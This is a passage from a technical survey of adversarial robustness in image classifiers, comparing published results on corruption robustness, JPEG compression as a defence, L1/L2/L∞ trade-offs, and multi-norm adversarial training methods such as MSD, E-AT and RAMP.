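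The most informative later test is in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), which varied the training budget. The table gives the accuracy of its ResNet-18 networks in per cent at each L2 budget, where 0 is standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
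| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy in fog and under changed contrast falls with each increase in the training budget, even at a budget one-fiftieth of the usual 0.5. This confirms Ford and colleagues' result with separately trained networks and shows that overly strong training is not the only cause of the harm. JPEG accuracy, by contrast, peaks at small budgets. After L∞ training, average corruption accuracy is 82.7% at a budget of 1/255 but 73.8% at the usual 8/255, which is slightly below standard training. Ford and colleagues found a gain at 8/255, but with a larger network and different training settings.

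The budget also helps explain why researchers disagreed about adversarial training as a defence against corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ training can greatly reduce corruption robustness on ImageNet, especially against fog and contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier work used publicly released robust networks without adjusting the budget. With a well-chosen budget, adversarial training is a good defence against corruptions on CIFAR-10, but AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits, does better, reaching 86.6% on average.

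Brightness and frost fit the frequency explanation badly. *FastDINOv2* (2025), a study of how the order of training data affects frequency bias, classifies both as low-frequency corruptions, along with fog and contrast. Yet in Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 lowers accuracy under changed brightness only from 93.3% to 92.0% and raises accuracy under frost from 80.6% to 86.9%.

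Lost contrast may therefore matter more than low frequency itself. If fog or poor lighting reduces all differences to a fifth, two neighbouring areas that differed by 80/255 now differ by 16/255. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 could remove that difference by moving each side halfway, so adversarial training discourages the network from relying on it. Added brightness leaves most differences intact. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would also explain why training on fog-like noise did not help, since that noise adds variation without reducing the contrast of the original image.

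More recent work also suggests that the role of frequency varies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a network is most sensitive to depends on the dataset, training method and architecture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that pruning low-frequency components improved accuracy in fog by up to 40% in its texture experiments. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same in fog as on clean images, which the paper attributes to a more balanced use of frequencies. These networks were not adversarially trained, so the result doesn't contradict the drop that Ford and colleagues found.

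### Colour changes that nobody optimised

A large colour change such as brightening can be almost harmless when nobody chooses it to fool the network. Kireev and colleagues found that brightened images lie an average L2 distance of 2.3 from the clean ones at the mildest level and 13 at the strongest, which is 26 times the usual L2 budget. Yet Mądry and colleagues' network is 87.1% accurate on brightened images, 0.2 points less than on clean ones.

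Changes to the colour channels seem to do more damage. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), four robustly trained ResNet-18 networks have an average accuracy of between 64.7% and 69.9% under these changes. Accuracy also varies widely between classes, falling to between 47.9% and 55.4% on the worst class.

These scores are far above the 8.4% that Mądry and colleagues' network scored under Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour shifts. Part of the difference is that a hue shift changes colours much more drastically, but the attack's repeated search also matters. If each random draw had a 0.5% chance of fooling the network on a given image, accuracy on a single draw would be 99.5%, but at least one of 1,000 independent draws would succeed 99.3% of the time.

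### Compression as a defence

Researchers have proposed JPEG compression several times as a way to clean attacked images before classification, because they expect adversarial perturbations to consist largely of fine detail, which JPEG stores coarsely or discards. This defence needs no retraining and can be used with any classifier.

The quantisation table shows why JPEG compression could work against an attacker who doesn't account for it. At quality 50, the step for the finest brightness ripple, C₇,₇, is 99. If that coefficient starts at zero, the attacker must move it by at least 49.5, or rounding will return it to zero. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move it by at most about 53, and only by using the whole block for that ripple, so rounding removes most ordinary perturbations at this frequency. The same budget can move the coarse coefficient C₁,₁ just as far, and its step is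 only 12, so an attacker who knows about the compression can use coarser patterns.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested JPEG compression as a defence on CIFAR-10 by compressing images before a standard ResNet-56 classified them. The table compares this defence with the same network without compression and with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. All attacks have an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

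| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| BIM, white-box | 0.0 | 3.2 | 48.3 |
| NES, output scores only | 0.0 | 2.1 | 65.5 |
| NATTACK, output scores only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.6 |
| BIM, transferred from another network | 70.3 | 58.9 | 70.2 |

BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. Compression made this attack harder by raising the median perturbation needed to fool the network from about 0.5/255 to 2/255, but that is still only a quarter of the usual budget. Compression also lowered clean accuracy by nearly 12 points. Standard networks similarly lose accuracy on the JPEG-compressed images in CIFAR-10-C.

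Against transferred attacks, JPEG compression is worse than no defence, because it lowers clean accuracy without reducing the attack's effect. Both versions of the network lose about 22 points. One reason may be that Dong and colleagues made the transferred images by attacking TRADES, an adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations made against an adversarially trained network lie mostly in low frequencies, much like natural images, and JPEG preserves low frequencies. Perturbations made against a standard network might not survive compression as well.

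JPEG's rounding step also hinders white-box attackers because it has zero slope, which blocks the gradient. This obstacle is easy to mistake for robustness. Shin and Song's cubic approximation solves the problem, as does the simpler straight-through estimator that *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses. The estimator rounds exactly on the forward pass and assumes a slope of 1 on the backward pass, since the rounded value rises overall by one unit for every unit of input. Both methods give the attacker a usable gradient that favours changes that survive compression.

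In *Keep It Real* (2025), a JPEG-defended classifier had 70.3% accuracy on unattacked images, 65.7% under a black-box PGD attack, and only 8.7% under a white-box one. Attackers who can alter the image after compression don't need a gradient through JPEG. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compression makes such attacks stronger.

JPEG compression can still give some protection when an attacker accounts for it. *DRIFT* (2026) tested adversarial patches against robot-control models with compression at quality 50. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when its optimisation left out the compression and 28.7% when it included it, still well below its success rate without the defence. Compression may therefore be a useful extra obstacle that takes little computation, but it cannot replace adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

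### From the average case to the worst case

Ordinary JPEG compression rounds each coefficient, moving it by at most half a quantisation step. Apart from the averaging of the colour channels, a compressed image is therefore one that a JPEG attacker with a budget of half a step could choose. But the attacker chooses the sign of every change to raise the classifier's loss, while rounding errors lower the loss about as often as they raise it. If all 1,536 coefficients mattered equally, the loss changed linearly and rounding errors were random, the attacker would raise the loss by about 68 times as much as rounding typically changes it.

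Ford and colleagues work out a similar relationship for Gaussian noise. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, its nearest error lies at a distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away in L2, although a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. They found roughly the same relationship in real CIFAR-10 networks. To move the nearest error out to the standard L2 budget of 0.5, the error rate would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million, and no benchmark with a few noisy copies of each image could measure that.

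Poor average-case results are thus more informative about attacks than good ones. If an attacker can choose the severity of fog, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network cannot exceed 44.2%, its accuracy in the heaviest fog. But a high average sets no useful lower limit on robust accuracy, and one can even rise while the other falls. Kireev and colleagues got their best accuracy on corruptions by training with an L∞ budget of 1/255, which is far too small to defend against the standard 8/255 attack.

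Resistance to attacks also does not guarantee resistance to noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ford and colleagues found that an L∞-trained network was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise, while an ordinary one reached 96.9%. They still recommend noise as a quick check on new defences, because the test doesn't use gradients, so zero gradients cannot distort the result. They tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression, and none improved accuracy under noise.

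## L1 and L2 perturbations against L∞-trained classifiers, from 2019

An attacker can add a number to each colour value, without recolouring or warping the image, and still leave the L∞ ball by limiting the L2 or L1 norm of the change instead. Most work that tests L1 on CIFAR-10 uses a budget of 12. The L1 ball of that size and the usual L∞ and L2 balls each contain perturbations that the other two exclude.

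### The three balls in 3,072 dimensions

The table gives the size of some extreme perturbations in all three norms.

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| L2 budget spread evenly | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 28 |
| L2 budget on one value | 128/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 budget spread evenly | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |
| Four black pixels turn white | 255/255 | 3.5 | 12 |

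An L∞ attack that changes every value by the maximum allowed has an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget and an L1 norm eight times the L1 budget. But an L2 attack can change a single value by about 16 times the L∞ bound, and an L1 attack can turn four pixels from black to white.

A linear classifier shows why robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. It multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Ignoring the limits of the colour range, the most that an attacker can change the score is

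$$\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1 \text{ under } L_\infty, \qquad \epsilon_2\|w\|_2 \text{ under } L_2, \qquad \epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty \text{ under } L_1$$

where w is the list of weights. L∞ training keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, but it doesn't matter to an L∞ attacker how that sum is distributed. Suppose the weights are positive and sum to 1. The L∞ attacker can then change the score by 0.031, however many values share the weight. If all 3,072 values share it equally, the L1 attacker can change the score by only 0.004. If 100 values share it, the L1 attacker can change the score by 0.12.

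### A trade-off theorem

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several types of attack at once. They first proved that in one simple artificial problem it cannot. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$$

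For example, if d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 50.8% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features matches it 97.7%of the time.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so that together they indicate the wrong label. The same attacker can hardly change the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but would need a budget of 400 to shift all the weak features. A classifier can therefore resist the L∞ attack by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attack by relying on the weak ones.

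By the theorem, no classifier can resist both L∞ perturbations with a budget of 2η and L1 perturbations with a budget of 2. Any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2, which is no better than always guessing the same label.

The proof compares a positive example under the L∞ attack with a negative example under the L1 attack. In the first, the attack has made the weak features look negative and left the strong one alone. In the second, the attack has made the strong feature look positive and left the weak ones alone. Both examples now have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier answers "positive" with the same probability p on each, and one of those answers is wrong. Let q be the probability of a "positive" answer on the mirror-image mixture, with a negative-looking strong feature and positive-looking weak ones. Then

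$$\text{accuracy under } L_\infty = \tfrac12(1+p-q), \qquad \text{accuracy under } L_1 = \tfrac12(1+q-p)$$

and the two always sum to 1. These are only two particular attacks within the budgets, so the worst-case accuracies can sum to less but never to more.

The result is sensitive to the budgets. For α = 2, when Tramèr and Boneh cut the L∞ budget by a quarter and raised the L1 budget to 3, they found a non-linear classifier with at most 35% error against an attacker who can choose either attack. This classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage from an L1 attack on that feature. However, an attacker who uses part of each budget at once can still reduce every classifier to chance accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar trade-off between L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. They note that real data are much more complex than their model, so the theorem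 does not show that a trade-off is inevitable for photographs.

### Training on the average or the maximum

For CIFAR-10, they tested two ways of training against several attacks. Average training runs every attack on each image and trains on all the results. Maximum training also runs every attack but trains only on the result with the highest loss:

$$\text{average: } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \qquad\quad \text{maximum: } \max_i\, \max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

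Their budgets were 4/255 in L∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1, both smaller than usual. The table gives the accuracy of their wide ResNets, in per cent, on 1,000 test images. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under both attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
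| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Maximum | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

L∞ training leaves the network very vulnerable to L1 attacks, while L1 training gives considerable protection against this small L∞ budget. Training on both attacks gives the best union accuracy. If one network could match the L∞-trained network under L∞ attack and the L1-trained network under L1 attack, and the same images were vulnerable to both attacks, its union accuracy would be 66.2%. Maximum training, a way of training on both attacks, falls 5 points short of that figure.

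The theorem may not explain that gap. Both multi-attack networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the gap appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may memorise more because they fail to learn features that resist both attacks. If so, more training data might narrow the gap, although it could not do so in the artificial problem.

The L∞-trained network kept only 8.9% accuracy when the attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels. A network trained on these rotations and shifts kept 82.5% accuracy against them but 0.0% against L∞ noise. Maximum training, which trains on the stronger of the two attacks for each image, kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one.

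Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker mix two attacks, for example with 40% of one budget and 60% of the other. Mixing L∞ with rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of the maximum-trained network from 65.7% to 56.0%, but mixing L∞ with L1 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The L1 result is close to what they had proved for linear classifiers, where mixing two norm-bounded perturbations never changes the score more than the better of the two alone.

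### Multi steepest descent

Maximum training runs its attacks separately, so each one explores only its own ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined them into one attack called multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, it computes one candidate for each norm and keeps the candidate with the highest loss:

$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_p\big(\delta^t + v_p(\delta^t)\big) \text{ for } p\in\{1,2,\infty\}, \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{t+1},\,y)$$

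v_p is the step suited to norm p, and Π_p projects the result onto that norm's ball. The L∞ step moves all values equally far, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients. The attack can therefore begin with faint noise over the whole image and switch to a few large changes if these raise the loss more. All three candidates use the same gradient, so MSD training takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, compared with about three times as long for maximum training over three norms.

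Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Their accuracy in per cent was:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| L2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| Maximum | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

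MSD has the best union accuracy by 6.4 points and is only slightly less accurate under L∞ than the L∞ specialist. Maximum training does worse than average training, the reverse of Tramèr and Boneh's result. Maini and colleagues found these two simpler methods hard to tune and argue that they often produce a poor compromise between the norms. But all of these L1 figures come from attacks that turned out to be too weak.

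### Why earlier L1 attacks overstated robustness

Standard PGD works badly in L1 because the steepest step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so ten steps would change at most ten of the image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack, SLIDE, therefore changes a fixed share of the values at each step, and Maini and colleagues used a similar method. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found two remaining weaknesses in these attacks.

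The attacks first projected the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clipped every colour value to between 0 and 1, which can waste part of the budget. Suppose the budget allows a total change of 1, and the attacker wants to add 0.9 to a value of 0.9 and 0.7 to a value of 0.3. These changes add up to 1.6, so the projection reduces each by 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because the value cannot exceed 1. The total change is now 0.5, half the budget.

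Croce and Hein worked out the exact projection onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both limits. In this example, it raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by the full 0.7. It takes about as long to compute as the ordinary L1 projection, and it makes the older attacks slightly stronger too.

The other weakness is that the attack changes a fixed share of the values. The steepest step within the colour range changes the value with the largest gradient until it reaches 0 or 1, then the value with the next largest gradient, and so on until it uses up the budget. The number of values changed therefore depends on the image and the gradient. Croce and Hein calculate that for random images the expected number is more than twice the budget, or over 24 values for a budget of 12.

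Croce and Hein's L1-APGD attack starts by changing a fifth of all values, then adjusts that share based on the best perturbation found so far. It first searches a ball three times the allowed size, then one twice the allowed size, and finally one of the allowed size. Croce and Hein combined it with two other attacks to make an L1 version of AutoAttack.

Under this test at a budget of 12, Maini and colleagues' MSD network had an L1 accuracy of 46.5%, down from the reported 53.0%, and their average-trained network had 46.8%, down from 54.0%. The MSD network's union accuracy must therefore be below the 47.0% in the table above. Two other defences lost much more. One fell from a reported 59.6% to 7.6%, and a retrained copy of the other, which had a reported accuracy of 81.2%, scored 15.1%. A standard L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 4.9%.

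The stronger attack also made L1 training effective. Maini and colleagues' L1-trained network had kept only 7.9% accuracy under L1 attacks, apparently because it had learned to resist its training attack but not others. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 with ten steps of L1-APGD, and it kept 60.3%. They suspect that the older attacks changed nearly the same number of values in each perturbation, so training never covered the rest of the L1 ball, but they leave this question open.

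L1 is still the weak point of L∞-trained networks in recent tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten RobustBench models, worst-case accuracy over several norms is on average 23.5 percentage points below L∞ accuracy. The five L∞-trained networks that Croce and Hein fine-tuned had much larger gaps before fine-tuning, of 46 to 58 points, so the size of the gap depends on the models and perturbation budgets tested.

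### The convex hull argument

Training against three norms takes a lot of computation. Croce and Hein (2021) argue in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* that the L2 attack is unnecessary. Their argument concerns the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls, which contains both balls and every point on a line segment joining a point in one to a point in the other.

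The L1 and L∞ balls alone do not cover enough of the L2 ball. A perturbation lies outside both if it changes one value by slightly more than 8/255 and spreads the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the other 3,071 values, about 1/255 each. Its L2 length is about 0.22, well below the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

The convex hull is much larger. The largest L2 ball that fits inside it has radius

$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

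where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, which does not match their formula.) A good approximation is the square root of ε₁ times ε∞.

This number can be derived from the linear classifier described earlier. Let m be its margin, the change in score needed to alter the label. If the classifier resists the L1 attack, no weight can exceed m/12. If it also resists the L∞ attack, the absolute weights can sum to at most m divided by 8/255. The L2 attacker does best when the classifier puts the largest allowed weight on as many values as the sum permits, which is about 382. The weight vector then has length about √382 × m/12, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length 12/√382 ≈ 0.61 to change the score by m.

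The argument is exact for affine classifiers, which add a constant to a linear score, because their decision boundary is flat. If two perturbed images lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every image on the line between them. A network's boundary can bend, so an image between two correctly labelled ones may be mislabelled. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are affine within each of many small regions, but the line between two perturbed images can cross several of them. Croce and Hein therefore offer the result only as a rule of thumb for networks.

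Their experiments support it. They trained networks with several pairs of L∞ and L1 budgets, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24, chosen so that the convex hull of the two balls always contained an L2 ball of about the same size. The L2 radius covered by the two balls alone more than tripled across these pairs, but the networks' L2 robustness stayed nearly the same. During maximum and MSD training, the L2 attack almost never raised the loss most. The L∞ attack did so most often, three to four times as often as the L1 attack.

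### Fine-tuning for three epochs

Croce and Hein's training method, E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), uses only the L1 and L∞ attacks, one per batch. It picks each attack with a probability proportional to the network's recent error under that attack. For example, if the error is 90% under L1 and 50% under L∞, E-AT uses the L1 attack on 64% of the batches. An epoch on a ResNet-18 takes 160 seconds, compared with 306 for MSD and 466 for maximum training.

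They found that three epochs of E-AT could add robustness in the other norms to an existing network. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a large L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 before and after different kinds of fine-tuning, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

| Network | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, L∞-trained | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| Fine-tuned with E-AT | 54.3 | 78.2 | 58.3 |
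| Fine-tuned on L2 only | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 only | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |

E-AT raises union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowers L∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. It also raises L2 accuracy by 11.3 points without using any L2 attack, as expected from the convex hull argument. The network fine-tuned on L1 alone loses almost half of its L∞ accuracy, so fine-tuning can quickly remove robustness gained in earlier training.

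An L2-trained network of the same size reached a similar union accuracy of 49.7% after E-AT. When E-AT started from an ordinary network, clean accuracy dropped sharply, and even after 15 epochs union accuracy stayed below that of the networks that had started out robust in one norm. Fine-tuning seems to adapt robust features that are already present, which would explain why so few epochs are enough.

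### RAMP and the size of recent gains

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, try to keep more of the original robustness. They noticed that one epoch of fine-tuning on L1 examples, or with E-AT, already removes much of an L∞-trained network's L∞ robustness. RAMP makes an L∞ and an L1 version of each image and trains with the loss

$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the loss of maximum training on the L1 and L∞ versions of each image. The second applies only to images that the network labels correctly under the L∞ attack, and penalises differences between the network's output probabilities for the two versions. This pushes its prediction for the L1 version towards its already correct prediction for the L∞ version.

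When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training to try to limit the loss of clean accuracy. In each epoch, it calculates how ordinary and adversarial training would each change every layer. If a layer's two changes point in broadly similar directions, RAMP mixes part of the ordinary change into the update. Otherwise, it leaves the ordinary change out.

The table compares the methods on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. SAT is an older method that picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. Most of the figures come from Croce and Hein, and the RAMP figures come from Jiang and Singh.

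| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Average | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Maximum | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
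| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |

Training on more than one norm helps a lot, but the choice of method matters much less. MSD's large lead over maximum training has disappeared in these retrained networks. RAMP's best result is 0.6 points above maximum training, about the same as the variation between repeated runs. RAMP has clearer advantages in clean accuracy and in fine-tuning large networks. Its λ = 2 version matches maximum training's union accuracy and has 1.7 points higher clean accuracy. When used to fine-tune a WideResNet-70-16, RAMP reaches a union accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT.

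Averages over the three norms hide differences between methods. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the five multi-norm methods average between 53.4% and 54.2%, but their union accuracies range from 40.1% to 44.0%. The six methods in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also have similar averages, from 52.9% to 54.0%, under norm-bounded attacks on CIFAR-10.

Jiang and Singh also changed the budgets, which tests the convex hull argument in cases where it gives no guarantee. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained from scratch, with an L1 budget of 12 throughout.

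| Training | L2, at L∞ 2/255 and L2 0.5 | Union | L2, at L∞ 8/255 and L2 1.5 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 64.1 | 55.4 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Maximum | 63.6 | 56.4 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 64.9 | 59.1 | 37.2 | 37.1 |

An L2 budget of 1.5 is far outside the convex hull, whose L2 radius is 0.61, and E-AT's accuracy there is 10 points lower than maximum training's because E-AT never trains on L2 examples. With the smaller L∞ budget, the hull's radius is 0.31, so an L2 budget of 0.5 is also outside it, yet E-AT has about the same L2 accuracy as maximum training. The radius is therefore a reasonable guide to when L2 attacks are safe to leave out of training, but robustness can extend somewhat beyond it. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports a new best union accuracy at both sets of budgets.

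### Several norms against attacks without a norm bound

Croce and Hein also tested whether training on several norms helps against attacks that are not norm-bounded in pixel space. The table shows the accuracy of their WideResNet-28-10 networks in per cent. The sparse attack changes a limited number of pixels by any amount, the patch attack changes one small area, and the frame attack changes the border.

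| Attack | L∞-trained | L1-trained | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 7.3 | 40.9 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 21.6 | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| Frame | 26.2 | 21.1 | 30.5 |
| JPEG | 5.1 | 25.5 | 38.7 |
| Fog | 36.0 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 35.9 | 20.6 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 52.5 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Elastic | 59.4 | 53.3 | 58.6 |
| Union of all eight | 2.0 | 8.6 | 15.9 |

E-AT's union accuracy is almost eight times that of L∞ training, but adding norms to training seems to help with only some kinds of unseen attack. E-AT improves accuracy against sparse and patch attacks, which is unsurprising because they make large changes to a few pixels, much like L1 attacks. The gain against the JPEG attack is more interesting, because E-AT does much better than either L∞ or L1 training alone. Against fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic warping, E-AT is slightly worse than L∞ training.

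Jiang and Singh tested six of these attack types, apparently at milder settings, and got a similar result for JPEG. Accuracy under that attack was 33.4% with L∞ training, 60.3% with E-AT and 56.1% with RAMP. RAMP had the best union accuracy, 26.1%, compared with 21.9% for E-AT and 19.1% for L∞ training.

### Transfer between budgets of one norm

Even within the L∞ norm, a network trained at one budget may do badly at another. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks at five L∞ budgets and tested each at all five with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the test budget across the top.

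| Training budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| Random | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others, because the best network at each test budget is nearly always the one trained at that budget. The table supports a weaker claim, since robustness transfers quite well to smaller budgets, as expected. The network trained at 8/255 is only 3.5 points behind the specialist at 2/255 and slightly ahead of it at 4/255. Its main disadvantage is on clean images, where it is 11 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

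Robustness transfers much less well to larger perturbation budgets, although training with even a small budget helps considerably. Training at 1/255 raises accuracy at 2/255 from 8.9% to 76.8%, but accuracy at 8/255 is only 20.5%.

Choosing the budget at random during training is a simple compromise, with the best average of any fixed network in the table. Hou and Liu propose a more elaborate solution, the Threat Conditional Network, which takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale the network's internal activations. It reaches 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255, matching or beating the specialists at nearly every budget with 4.6% more parameters than one ordinary network. The method mainly avoids training and storing several specialists. Someone still has to decide which budget to expect, since a real attacker doesn't reveal it in advance.

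Budgets matter just as much in L1. In *Mind the Box*, raising the L1 budget from 8 to 12 lowers the L1-trained network's accuracy from 70.6% to 60.3%, and an L∞-trained ResNet-50's from 16.0% to 4.9%. Tramèr and Boneh used an L1 budget of only 7.8, which probably explains why their L∞-trained network kept 16.4% accuracy under L1 attacks when later L∞-trained networks kept well under 10%.

Scionis and colleagues search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, which gives accuracy at every budget, so they don't need to choose one. They rank each defence by how far its accuracy falls below the best achieved by any defence, measured across all budgets. Their combined L1 attacks match or beat AutoAttack on all 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences they held out for testing, so even the corrected L1 accuracies may be slightly too high.

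## The first measurements of transfer between attack types, 2019–2020

When two attacks have budgets in different units, low accuracy under one may mean that robustness does not transfer to it, or only that the tester chose a large budget. Kang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in two 2019 papers. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, they tested every attack at many budgets. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, they condensed such results into a score, calibrated for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

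### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet-100

The first paper uses only ImageNet-100, at 224 by 224 pixels, because Kang and colleagues believed that the elastic and JPEG attacks needed images of that size. It counts each combination of attack type and budget as a separate attack, for a total of 32. The L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic attacks have six or seven budgets each, and each budget is twice the one before. The L∞ budgets run from 1/255 to 32/255 and the elastic budgets from 0.25 to 16 pixels.

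Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on each type of attack at each maximum budget, drawing the training budget at random between zero and that maximum. They then tested every network against every attack, running the attacks for 50 steps (100 for Elastic), several times as many as in training.

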